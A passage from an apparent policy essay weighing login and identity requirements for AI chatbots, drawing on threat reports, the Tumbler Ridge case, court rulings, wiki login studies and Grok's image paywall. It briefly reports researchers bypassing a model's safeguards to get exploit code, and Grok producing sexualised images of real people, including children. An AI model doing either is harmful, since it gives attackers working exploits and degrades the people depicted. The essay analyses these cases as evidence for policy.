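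The operators exposed themselves largely through what they typed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports describing the centre to an unknown superior. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the chats provided information about campaigns that observers had not previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI didn't name a specific culprit, but it pointed to signs of a connection with Politology, which reportedly continues the influence work of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group.

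If the operators had been signed out, a report to a superior would have looked just as suspicious, and the centre's name would have linked it to other chats that mentioned the centre. But OpenAI would have found it harder to show that the same people had forged the documents, because a forgery needn't mention the centre. The operators' network addresses would have helped little, because they connected through VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia.

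The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. It did not identify the people or organisations responsible. A provider can match a draft with a published article whether or not the writer signed in. An account also links that draft to the writer's other drafts, which could show that the same operation was behind several of the journalists.

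In both cases OpenAI learned a good deal about what the operators were doing and roughly where they were, but it did not publish anyone's legal name. It still banned the accounts, exposed the campaigns and passed information to the authorities.

### Acting on other services

Banning an operation from ChatGPT does limited damage when the operation publishes its work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Their users wrote and translated posts for Rybar's own social media accounts. They also seem to have supplied content to X and Telegram accounts that had no open connection to Rybar, some of which appeared to come from other parts of the world.

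OpenAI could connect the two sets of social media accounts because their writers had used the same group of ChatGPT accounts. X and Telegram could then look for the rest of the network. If the writers had not logged in, OpenAI might have matched each post to a chat without realising that the same people had written them all.

A website or file is sometimes the most useful lead in an investigation. The security site CISO2CISO quotes OpenAI's account of ScopeCreep, malware whose developer used ChatGPT. Industry partners took down a malicious code repository while OpenAI banned the accounts, and OpenAI thought this quick response might have limited the damage. Removing the repository didn't require the developer's name, and investigators could have gotten the same lead from a guest who pasted in the same code.

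Companies can also recognise an actor from one another's reports. OpenAI (2025) used Anthropic's published findings to link an operation to an actor it had already disrupted. Such reports can describe an operation's fake names, websites and habits without identifying its members. These details are often more useful to other companies than a legal name, since organised operators are unlikely to sign up under their real names.

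Even a correct name may belong to someone with only a minor role in an operation. In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI (2025) described a scheme to get jobs under false pretences that involved core operators and contractors. The organisers also recruited people in North America to run laptops for them. If one of those people had gone through an ID check, investigators would have had a real passport but learned little about who was in charge. The same is true of the Social Research Center's employees in Latin America, who seem to have thought they were doing ordinary research.

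### Tumbler Ridge

A provider that has an account to investigate may still not call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account without calling the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school.

O'Leary explains that an automated system flagged the account and staff then reviewed it. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that OpenAI concluded the account had been misused in "furtherance of violent activities". But OpenAI's policy allowed a referral only for "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm with an interest in the case. Edelson, citing the Wall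 Street Journal, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about what the reviewers found. O'Leary writes that the reviewers did not identify credible and imminent planning. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's global affairs team overruled them. British Columbia's government filed a separate lawsuit on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province says Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and that it relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

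Neither side blames OpenAI's decision not to call the police on a missing name. OpenAI based that decision on a judgement about how dangerous the user was, so an ID check at sign-up would not obviously have changed the outcome. It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented the shooting, because that would have depended on what the police did over the next eight months.

OpenAI later used the shooter's name to find a second account, which it gave to the police. That search started with a known person and looked for their records, and it came too late to protect anyone.

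If the shooter had been signed out in June 2025, the same messages could still have triggered an alert, and reviewers could still have read them. A report to the police would have contained a network address, which might have led them to a household if the shooter wasn't using a VPN. OpenAI would have had no account to close. After the actual ban, returning through guest mode would have been easier than opening a second account, and OpenAI probably could not have used the shooter's name to find the guest chats.

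OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds its software uses. Most of these changes could also apply to guests, although returning guests are much harder to detect and the police would still have to identify them.

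A more recent referral did lead to an arrest. Kresak (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that an AI company told police about a chat in which a woman threatened to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office immediately. Because the threat included a place and a time, officers could have protected the building even if she had used the assistant without logging in, but they might not have found her. The arrest doesn't show that she would have carried out the threat.

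### When a court wants the chats

A court case usually has a known defendant, and someone wants to see what that person asked a chatbot. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post review that found at least 12 such cases in the United States in two years. Prosecutors, lawyers and judges have used chat histories in criminal and civil cases, and experts told the newspaper that these records reveal thoughts and intentions unusually clearly.

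Police can find a suspect's chats much more easily if the suspect was signed in. They can give the provider an email address or phone number, and the provider can look up the account. To find a guest's chats, they would need either the suspect's device, with the cookie still in its browser, or the suspect's network address and the times when the suspect was online. A warrant can only force a company to hand over records it has, so it won't help if the company never recorded anything linking the chats to the suspect. The chats themselves may still identify the writer, for example if they include details of a crime that only a few people knew.

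Victims may struggle to get records even when the provider knows whose they are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general complained of this when announcing the province's lawsuit. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the shooter's chats made public on 8 December, except for material about making explosives and other weapons.

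OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the US Stored Communications Act all weighed against releasing the chats. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act, which restricts companies' disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The RCMP had not asked the court to keep the chats sealed, and the province opposed sealing them.

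The families and the province want these records as evidence about OpenAI as well as the shooter. The judge said a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. If the shooter had used guest mode, the families would have had a much harder time proving those conversations took place. An account can therefore help victims hold a company responsible for what its chatbot said.

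### Whether the chance of being identified deters people

Deterrence is hard to measure because someone who decides not to ask a chatbot for help leaves no record. Published cases only show people whom the risk of discovery did not stop. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened another account after a ban. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists the Iranian operation Storm-2035 as a "recidivist" because it came back after an earlier disruption.

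These people also had unusually little to fear from being named. A government-backed operator in Moscow or Tehran is unlikely to face an American court. The Tumbler Ridge shooter died by suicide after the attack, and prosecution means little to someone who expects to die. Being identifiable should matter more to a person with a job and a reputation, such as someone thinking of harassing a former partner. The threat reports contain little about such people, so they can't show that logins fail to deter them.

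### What the reports can't count

The companies' threat reports are mostly about accounts that a company has banned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. A guest has no account to ban, so misuse by guests can hardly appear in reports like these. The reports therefore can't show that nearly all serious misuse comes from account holders.

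Suppose 100 harmful operations use accounts and another 100 use guest mode. The provider uncovers 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, then publishes a report on the accounts it banned. The report covers the 40 operations that used accounts and none of the 10 that used guest mode. It would look the same if guests had run 500 operations or only 5, so readers can't use it to estimate how much guests misuse the service.

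The limits on guest mode give the operators of a long influence campaign a reason to sign up, even if doing so puts them at greater risk. So it would be just as wrong to assume that much guest misuse goes unseen.

The reports probably also overrepresent careless operators. The Russian group might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had not used ChatGPT to write to its superiors. Court cases have a similar bias, since chats only become evidence when someone can show who wrote them.

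A provider could give outsiders a better picture by publishing how many guest chats its software flags, how many of those its reviewers judge serious, and how often investigators connect a guest with other chats or with a real person. It could do this without identifying anyone.

### The order that accounts couldn't satisfy

An episode in June 2026 showed that having an account doesn't establish someone's legal identity. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was public and more restricted, while a small number of trusted partners used Claude Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

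The US government learned of this and sent Anthropic an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

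Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, although the US order did not call for a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). It did so because the order took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

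Most of what an AI company might know about an account holder doesn't settle the person's nationality:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Email address | Anyone can open one |
| American phone number | Foreign residents and visitors can have one |
| Network address in the United States | The same people can use one, and so can anyone with a VPN |
| Card from an American bank | Banks also serve foreign customers |
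| American driving licence | Foreign residents can get one |
| Foreign passport | The holder may also be an American citizen |
| American passport | The holder is American, but someone else may be using the account |

Anthropic had begun ID checks for some Claude users in April, but it accepted driving licences, and most users had never had to show ID. Checking everyone's nationality would have meant collecting citizenship documents from hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count.

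Business customers made the problem harder. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies might have to control requests sent through their own software as well as direct logins. An American company could have foreign employees or contractors whose requests all reach Anthropic through the company's account. Greenberg Traurig calls the restrictions the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

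Anthropic complied but objected. It said many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On 26 June the government allowed certain American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

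During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. This request-level safeguard works the same way whatever the user's nationality. It also addresses the original concern better than the order did, since an American could have used the technique as easily as a foreigner.

### What a name can cost

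A referral can send police to someone harmless. Suppose that 10 of a service's million users are planning violence, and that under strict criteria it reports 4 of them along with 20 people who would never hurt anyone, so one report in six is right. If looser criteria raise those figures to 7 and 200, the police hear about three more dangerous people, but only about one report in 30 is right. The 180 additional harmless people might include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers making jokes. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones for the looser criteria it adopted.

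Police can also go to the wrong person. If they have only a guest's network address, they may question a parent about something a child typed, or a café owner about something a customer typed. Better attribution makes this mistake less likely, which is an argument for accounts. It doesn't help someone whom police identify correctly but who was never dangerous.

Records that can help an investigation can also reach people with other aims. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's description of chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police, companies and opponents in civil lawsuits can seek. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that people often use chatbots for health concerns, legal worries and emotional support. A patient who asked about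 an addiction while signed in could later be confronted with those questions in a custody dispute.

The Tumbler Ridge ruling may add to this risk. The judge decided only that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, and the case concerned a dead user whose chats were already partly public. But if other courts reach the same conclusion, people with no connection to a crime will have one less legal protection for their chats.

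Dissidents face a further danger because they can use an assistant in ways that resemble those of the people investigators are looking for. OpenAI described the Iranian operators as writing mainly in Persian and connecting through VPNs. An Iranian who opposes the government might do both, and might also ask for help with articles to publish under a false name. A provider that mistook this person for a propagandist might ban them unfairly, and the consequences could be far worse if it had also verified their identity and the records leaked.

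A provider that had verified everyone's nationality could have obeyed the June order without cutting off Americans. It would also have held a list of its users sorted by citizenship, which any government with power over the company could later demand.

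## What happened when websites required accounts or payment

AI companies don't seem to have published before-and-after figures for a login requirement. Wikis, which are websites that readers can edit, provide better evidence because they keep a public record of every change. Researchers can see what people contributed with and without accounts, and how much of it others removed. Payment is a stronger barrier than a login, and the main evidence on it comes from Grok's image tools on X, which began requiring a subscription in January 2026.

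### A sudden login on 136 wikis

In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied volunteer-run wikis on Wikia, a commercial host now called Fandom. Many cover video games or television shows. Wikia began requiring logins to edit 136 wikis that had previously let anyone edit, at the request or at least with the consent of local administrators. Hill and Shaw searched a random tenth of the wikis for advance announcements and found none, so most visitors probably learned of the change when they next tried to edit.

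A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a wiki about a cancelled show might be losing editors anyway. Hill and Shaw therefore adapted a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at the moment a rule changes. They compared each wiki with itself over about eight weeks on either side of the change, using roughly this model:

log(expected weekly count) = a + b × t + c × t² + τ × L

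Here t is the number of weeks from the change, and L is 0 before the login requirement and 1 after it. The numbers a, b and c describe each wiki's own trend, and τ is the jump that remains after accounting for that trend. For edits that other people later undid, τ was −1.477. Since e^−1.477 is about 0.23, the number of these edits fell by 77 percent.

Hill and Shaw counted an edit as low quality if someone else reverted it by restoring the page to exactly its earlier state. They measured high quality in two ways. They counted the edits that nobody reverted, and they scored each edit by giving each word it added one point for each of the next seven versions of the page in which the word survived. Ten words that lasted through all seven versions would score 70, but only 20 if someone removed them after two.

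The table shows the estimates for a typical wiki. The last column covers people who had already edited from an account before the change, with percentages calculated from the published coefficients.

| Weekly measure | Before | After | Change | Change among established members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.64 | 8.12 | +22% | Not applicable |
| Reverted edits | 44 | 10 | −77% | −55% |
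| Kept edits | 617 | 409 | −34% | −37% |
| Surviving-words score | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −38% |

The rise in new accounts is the weakest result. New accounts fell on 73 wikis and rose on 60, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when Hill and Shaw left out the largest wikis. The other results were more robust, though they also varied between wikis. Reverted edits fell on 102 wikis and rose on 33, while kept edits fell on 86 and rose on 50.

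The drop among established members is surprising because the new rule didn't affect them directly. Hill and Shaw think edits by strangers, even poor ones, prompted regular members to respond and improve the page. They can't test this explanation with their data.

The administrators also chose when to make the change. If they tended to act during a wave of vandalism, some of the later drop might have happened anyway. Hill and Shaw found no sign that this kind of problem explained their results, but they couldn't rule it out. They also don't claim that wikis that never required a login would respond the same way.

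### Why most of the lost edits were good

The login requirement stopped a much larger share of bad edits (those that someone reverted) than of good ones, but it stopped more good edits in total because most edits were good. Before the change, a typical wiki received 661 edits a week, of which 44, or 6.7 percent, were reverted. Afterwards it received 419, of which 10, or 2.4 percent, were reverted.

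So the requirement deterred 34 bad edits and 208 good ones. The wiki looked cleaner, but 86 percent of the edits it lost were worth keeping. Administrators could easily have missed this loss, because they had to clean up vandalism but had no way to see the good edits that people never made.

Hill and Shaw conclude that most communities should let people contribute without an account. They allow for exceptions when each bad act does enormous damage, but they saw no sign of such damage on these wikis, where undoing vandalism is usually easier than writing something useful.

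### Asking people to register

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has tested invitations to register that visitors could decline. These tests are better evidence of cause and effect than a rule that a whole wiki adopts at once, because the foundation could show an invitation to some visitors and not others, then compare the groups.

In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation tested two versions of a prompt to register on the English, German, French and Italian Wikipedias. Walling (2014), the product manager, reported that asking people to register as soon as they clicked "edit" tripled sign-ups in English and German and quadrupled them in French and Italian. It also reduced edits by unregistered users by about 25 percent. Asking people after they had finished an edit gained only a few accounts but did no measurable harm.

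Flaschen, Hammerstein and colleagues suggest in *Asking anonymous editors to register* that the early prompt may have made visitors think they had to register. A second test supported this. Productivity was 9 percent lower than with no prompt when the prompt made it clearer that people could continue without an account, and 30 percent lower when the prompt was less clear. The clearer prompt also raised sign-ups by less, 15 percent instead of 30.

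A newer design seems to have avoided most of the drawbacks. In spring 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation gave some mobile visitors a friendlier message that encouraged them to create an account but still let them edit without one. The Foundation's *Scale updated logged-out edit warning on mobile to all wikis* (2026) reports 27 percent more new accounts and no significant change in constructive edits. An AI company that wants more users to sign in could start with a similar invitation, though this would do little to stop determined misusers, who could decline it.

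### Two Wikipedias that banned unregistered editing

Portuguese Wikipedia went further and banned unregistered editing in October 2020. Érico (2020), who took part in the debate, wrote that unregistered editors were responsible for 85 percent of vandalism and that some of it stayed in articles for years. The Foundation tracked the results for nine months, comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier:

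| Monthly average | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | +20% | +26% | No change |
| Edits reverted within 48 hours | −47% | −44% | −47% |
| Blocks | −86% | −79% | −76% |
| Kept edits | −1% | +2% | +6% |
| Kept edits to content pages | −3% | −7% | +1% |

The Wikimedia Foundation's *IP Editing* concludes that Portuguese Wikipedia's ban on editing without an account had "no significant negative impact". In the first quarter of the ban, the site lost about one good edit for every seven bad ones it avoided, nearly the reverse of the pattern on the Wikia wikis. Later it had more good edits than a year earlier, though the growth was mainly on discussion, policy and user pages.

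The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. The Foundation's count of kept edits leaves out edits that undo vandalism, because these disappear when the vandalism does. Hill and Shaw's count appears to include them, so up to 34 of the 208 good edits lost each week on a typical Wikia wiki may have been edits that undid vandalism. Even without those, the wiki would have lost about five good edits for each bad one.

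The ban may also have caused a loss that the Portuguese figures don't show. Across all Wikipedias, editing grew by 13.5 percent in the first quarter of the ban, so Portuguese Wikipedia might have grown too if it had stayed open. The Foundation built a forecast to check this and found no statistical evidence of harm. Bayer, in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, points out that the Foundation's methods were simpler than Hill and Shaw's. Bayer also suggests that Wikipedia might do better than Wikia because the Foundation has invested in tools that help newcomers, which only people with accounts receive.

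Volunteers disagreed about what happened to the unregistered editors' good work. In the discussion under *Track metrics on Portuguese Wikipedia relating to IP-editing turn off* (Niharika, 2020), one volunteer estimated that unregistered editors made about 1,700 edits a day before the ban. Afterwards, about 700 of these seemed to move to new accounts and 1,000 disappeared. Scoring software classified about 18 percent of edits as damaging before the ban and 7 percent after it, which suggested that the missing edits were worse than average.

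Another volunteer showed that these figures could still hide a large loss:

| | Prevented | Moved to accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Good edits | 750 | 650 | 1,400 |

In this example, the share of damaging edits falls from 18 to 7 percent, but Portuguese Wikipedia loses 54 percent of the good edits that unregistered people used to make. The scoring software tended to overestimate how damaging unregistered editors' changes were, so the real drop in damage could be smaller.

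Accounts also made warnings more useful. One editor explained that Brazilian internet providers assign a new address each time someone connects, so a warning left for an address almost never reached the right person. Another said that people with accounts read and answered messages much more often. This supports the argument that logins make enforcement fairer, although only 19 editors responded to the Foundation's survey, 14 of whom favoured the ban.

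In October 2021, Persian Wikipedia began a six-month trial ban on unregistered edits to articles. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia* (2021) compares the week before the ban with a week in December. Reverted edits fell by 45 percent and kept edits by about 18 percent, so the site lost about 2.7 good edits for each bad one it avoided. The number of new accounts hardly changed.

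A volunteer who compared the two bans noted that Portuguese Wikipedia had sent people who clicked "edit" straight to the login page. Persian Wikipedia showed a message that also suggested asking for changes on an article's discussion page, but few people seem to have done so. How a site presents the login may therefore matter as much as requiring it. But two single weeks are weak evidence, and another volunteer noticed that reverts had started falling a week or two before the ban. Persian Wikipedia let people edit without accounts again in April 2022, because extending the ban would have required its editors to agree.

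### Temporary accounts

Wikipedia has since adopted a compromise between open editing and a required login. It used to publish the network address of anyone who edited without an account, but now gives them an automatic name, such as "~2025-01234-78", instead. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reports that English Wikipedia got these names after more than a thousand other wikis.

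Wikipedia administrators and some other trusted users can still see the IP address behind a temporary account. According to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*, they may disclose it in limited cases to deal with abuse, but may not publicly connect it to the temporary account's name when explaining a block.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared 30-day periods before and after the deployment on English and Spanish Wikipedia and two related sites. It found no significant change in registrations, edits, the share of edits by people who weren't logged in, or the total number of blocks. Blocks on network addresses made up a smaller share of all blocks after the deployment.

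This suggests that a website can hide its visitors' addresses from the public without an obvious rise in abuse, at least in the first weeks. It doesn't show that temporary names reduce abuse, and it is weak evidence about guests whose visits can't be linked, because trusted users could still look up the addresses. An AI company already keeps guests' addresses private, so the useful part for it would be the stable label, which could link a guest's chats without registration.

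### Grok's paywall

Grok can also answer people publicly on the social network X. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature to alter real photographs, and many used it to undress people or put them in sexual poses. The Independent reports that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

Grok's notice to users gave no reason for the paywall. Nolan explained that subscribers have card details on file, so in theory it is easier to identify those who misuse the tool. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, doubted that this would work, because people can give false details or use temporary payment methods. Ajder also objected that identification helps only after someone has made an image and does not stop the model from making another.

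Users had turned photographs of Ashley St. Clair into sexualised images, and she said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the paywall simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

People could also get around the paywall by using the separate Grok app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the app still made images for people without a subscription. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the app could reportedly still undress people in photographs after the technical restrictions of 14 January.

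The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH, with help from AI, classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. From this sample, the CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

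The New York Times (2026) found 41 percent, or 1.8 million images, in its own, more conservative count. It counted only sexualised images of women, while CCDH also included men and children. The periods also differed slightly, as the newspaper's count covered nine days.

### A small group behind most of the cases

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok after the restrictions. X had turned down their request for official data access, so they used ten accounts of their own to read Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image.

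They looked for non-consensual intimate imagery, which they defined as AI-made sexualised pictures of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. They found cases in three steps:

1. A model that can read text and images checked whether the user had asked for such a picture and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations.
2. One person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041.
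3. The reviewer then checked how users described the person in the picture. In 57 cases they presented it as themselves. Without those, the share is 2.94 percent.

Most requests were to change an existing picture. Users asked Grok to open a shirt, make a fabric transparent or swap an outfit, and about three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Many of these instructions could look harmless without the photograph, which may help explain how they got past the technical restrictions.

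The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Most of these users appeared only once, but a small group came back repeatedly:

| Group | Users | Cases | Cases after each user's first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 669 | 0 |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 687 |
| All | 839 | 1,526 | 687 |

If X had stopped every user after their first case in the sample, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45 percent. The nine most active users accounted for 309 cases. Banning only those nine, each after their third case, would have prevented 282 cases (309 − 27), or 18 percent of the total.

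This calculation assumes that X recognises each case at once and that nobody returns on another account. If X were slower or people did return, bans would prevent fewer cases. On the other hand, the sample probably understates how often people came back. If it included one conversation in ten, for example, someone with ten cases would appear only once on average and look like a one-time user. Some people may also have used several accounts, which would make one person's repeat misuse look like misuse by different people.

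X also couldn't safely ban people based on the software's flags alone. The reviewer rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 flagged conversations, so an automatic rule would have wrongly punished many users. Some people may also have been editing pictures of themselves.

Posting a request to Grok on X requires an X account, so X could link each user's public requests, which an AI company can't do with guests. The nine most active users in this sample still averaged 34 cases each in 37 days, counting only the cases in the sample.

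### Why the two Grok figures can't measure the paywall

CCDH's 65 percent and the 3 percent that Fontana and colleagues found measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the paywall nearly solved the problem. CCDH counted sexualised images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which someone explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok complied. A sexualised picture of an invented character wouldn't count under the narrower definition. The gap between CCDH's and The New York Times's figures shows how much a definition can matter, even when the images come from nearly the same days.

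Other things also changed between the two periods:

| Barrier on X | 29 December to 8 January | 9 to 13 January | 19 February to 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| X account | Required | Required | Required |
| Paid subscription | Not required | Required | Required under the rule of 9 January |
| Technical limits on undressing real people | None announced | None announced | In place since 14 January, but some requests got through |

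Even if the paywall had done nothing, the number of cases could have fallen because of the technical limits, the investigations that several governments had opened, or the end of a viral trend. Fontana and colleagues also couldn't retrieve the pictures for 1,436 conversations, so X may have removed some of the worst images before they could see them.

Fontana and colleagues assume both restrictions were in force throughout their study, but they didn't test whether an unpaid account could still get an image. If the paywall worked, all 839 users had a paid subscription, and having payment details on file didn't deter them. If it didn't always work, some may have used Grok for free. The study also has no comparable data from before January, so it can't show whether misuse rose or fell.

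The five days from 9 to 13 January would give a better measure of the paywall's effect, because the technical limits hadn't started. A study would need to apply the same definition to images from just before and just after 9 January, and count the number of harmful images as well as their share. A paywall that reduced harmless and harmful images in equal proportion would prevent a lot of harm but leave the share unchanged. CCDH's sample can't support this comparison because it stops on the day the paywall began.

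### From public edits to private prompts

Some of the wiki results probably don't apply to AI assistants. Established wiki members edited less when strangers stopped contributing, but ChatGPT subscribers don't see guests' chats and have no reason to ask fewer questions when guests leave. A lost chat also mainly affects the person who wanted the answer, while a lost wiki edit affects every later reader.

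Someone who wants an assistant's help also has more reason to sign up than a wiki editor does. They might get help with a job application, whereas an editor gets almost nothing for fixing a missing comma and may be put off by even a short form. Requiring a login might therefore reduce legitimate use of an assistant by less than the 34 percent drop in good contributions on Wikia wikis. But people with questions about an addiction or an abusive partner have a reason to avoid accounts that few wiki editors share, so even a small average drop could include a large one among the people who most need privacy.

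A login would probably stop a smaller share of serious misuse of AI assistants than of vandalism on websites. Vandals often want a quick laugh or an audience, and a sign-up form may make them lose interest. A fraudster who expects to make money from scam emails will fill it in. Grok's public replies also let users humiliate someone in front of an audience, a motive that is missing when a chatbot answers in private. A login on a private assistant might put off people who are only testing what it will say, but they do the least harm.

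Even if a login were as selective as it was on Wikia, its cost would depend on how rare misuse is. Suppose it stops 77 percent of harmful chats and 34 percent of harmless ones. If b is the share of chats that are harmful, the number of harmless chats lost for each harmful one prevented is

0.34 × (1 − b) ÷ (0.77 × b)

| Share of chats that are harmful | Harmless chats lost for each harmful one prevented |
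|---|---|
| 31% | 1 |
| 6.7%, as on a typical Wikia wiki | 6 |
| 3%, about the share in the Grok sample | 14 |
| 1% | 44 |
| 0.01%, as with one misuser among 10,000 equally active users | About 4,400 |

Losing 4,400 chats to prevent one serious fraud might be worth it if most of them were idle questions that people could have typed into a search engine. It wouldn't be worth it if the harmful chat was only a rude poem. Wiki editors can undo most damage with a click, but nobody can undo a fraud or an attack that way, so Hill and Shaw's exception for very damaging acts is more likely to apply to an assistant.

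The concentration of misuse among a few people may be more likely to carry over to private use, because it depends more on their habits than on an audience. Someone who repeatedly makes sexualised pictures of a colleague might also do so in private. But Fontana and colleagues did not observe private use of Grok, and other kinds of misuse may be less repetitive. A provider could check this among its own account holders by measuring what share of confirmed violations come from people with an earlier one. If the share were close to 45 percent, being unable to recognise returning guests would be a serious problem. If it were 5 percent, banning people after a first violation would prevent little misuse, and the provider would do better to improve the safeguards on each request.

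## Real-name rules and the effect of being watched

Wikis that require a login usually let people stay pseudonymous. In 2007 South Korea went further and made people prove who they were before they could comment on popular websites.

Being identifiable can change how people behave because they may feel ashamed in front of an audience, such as friends or other readers, or fear that a company or government will punish them. Fear of punishment matters more in a private chat, which has almost no audience. The Korean law is useful here because it required websites to know people's names but not to display them.

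### What the Korean law required

South Korea first applied identity checks to election websites. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* traces these checks to a 2004 change in election law, when politicians worried about how unregulated online speech would affect results. Online attacks on private individuals then built support for a broader law. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) describes one case, in which a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. Another passenger posted photographs of her, and within days strangers had made her identity and past public.

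The broader law came into force in July 2007. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), it worked like this:

1. Before someone could post, the website had to verify their identity. It usually paid a credit-rating agency to check the person's name against their resident registration number, a national identification number, or to check a mobile phone or credit card number.
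2. The person could then post, under a nickname if the website allowed it.
3. The website had to keep the identity record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterwards.
4. Law enforcement agencies could ask the website for the person's data.

A website that ignored an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $30,000. At first the law covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153.

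People could still read without an identity check. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) notes that the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, also exempted blogs and social networks, including Facebook and Twitter, because it treated them as private spaces. YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

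### Whether abuse fell

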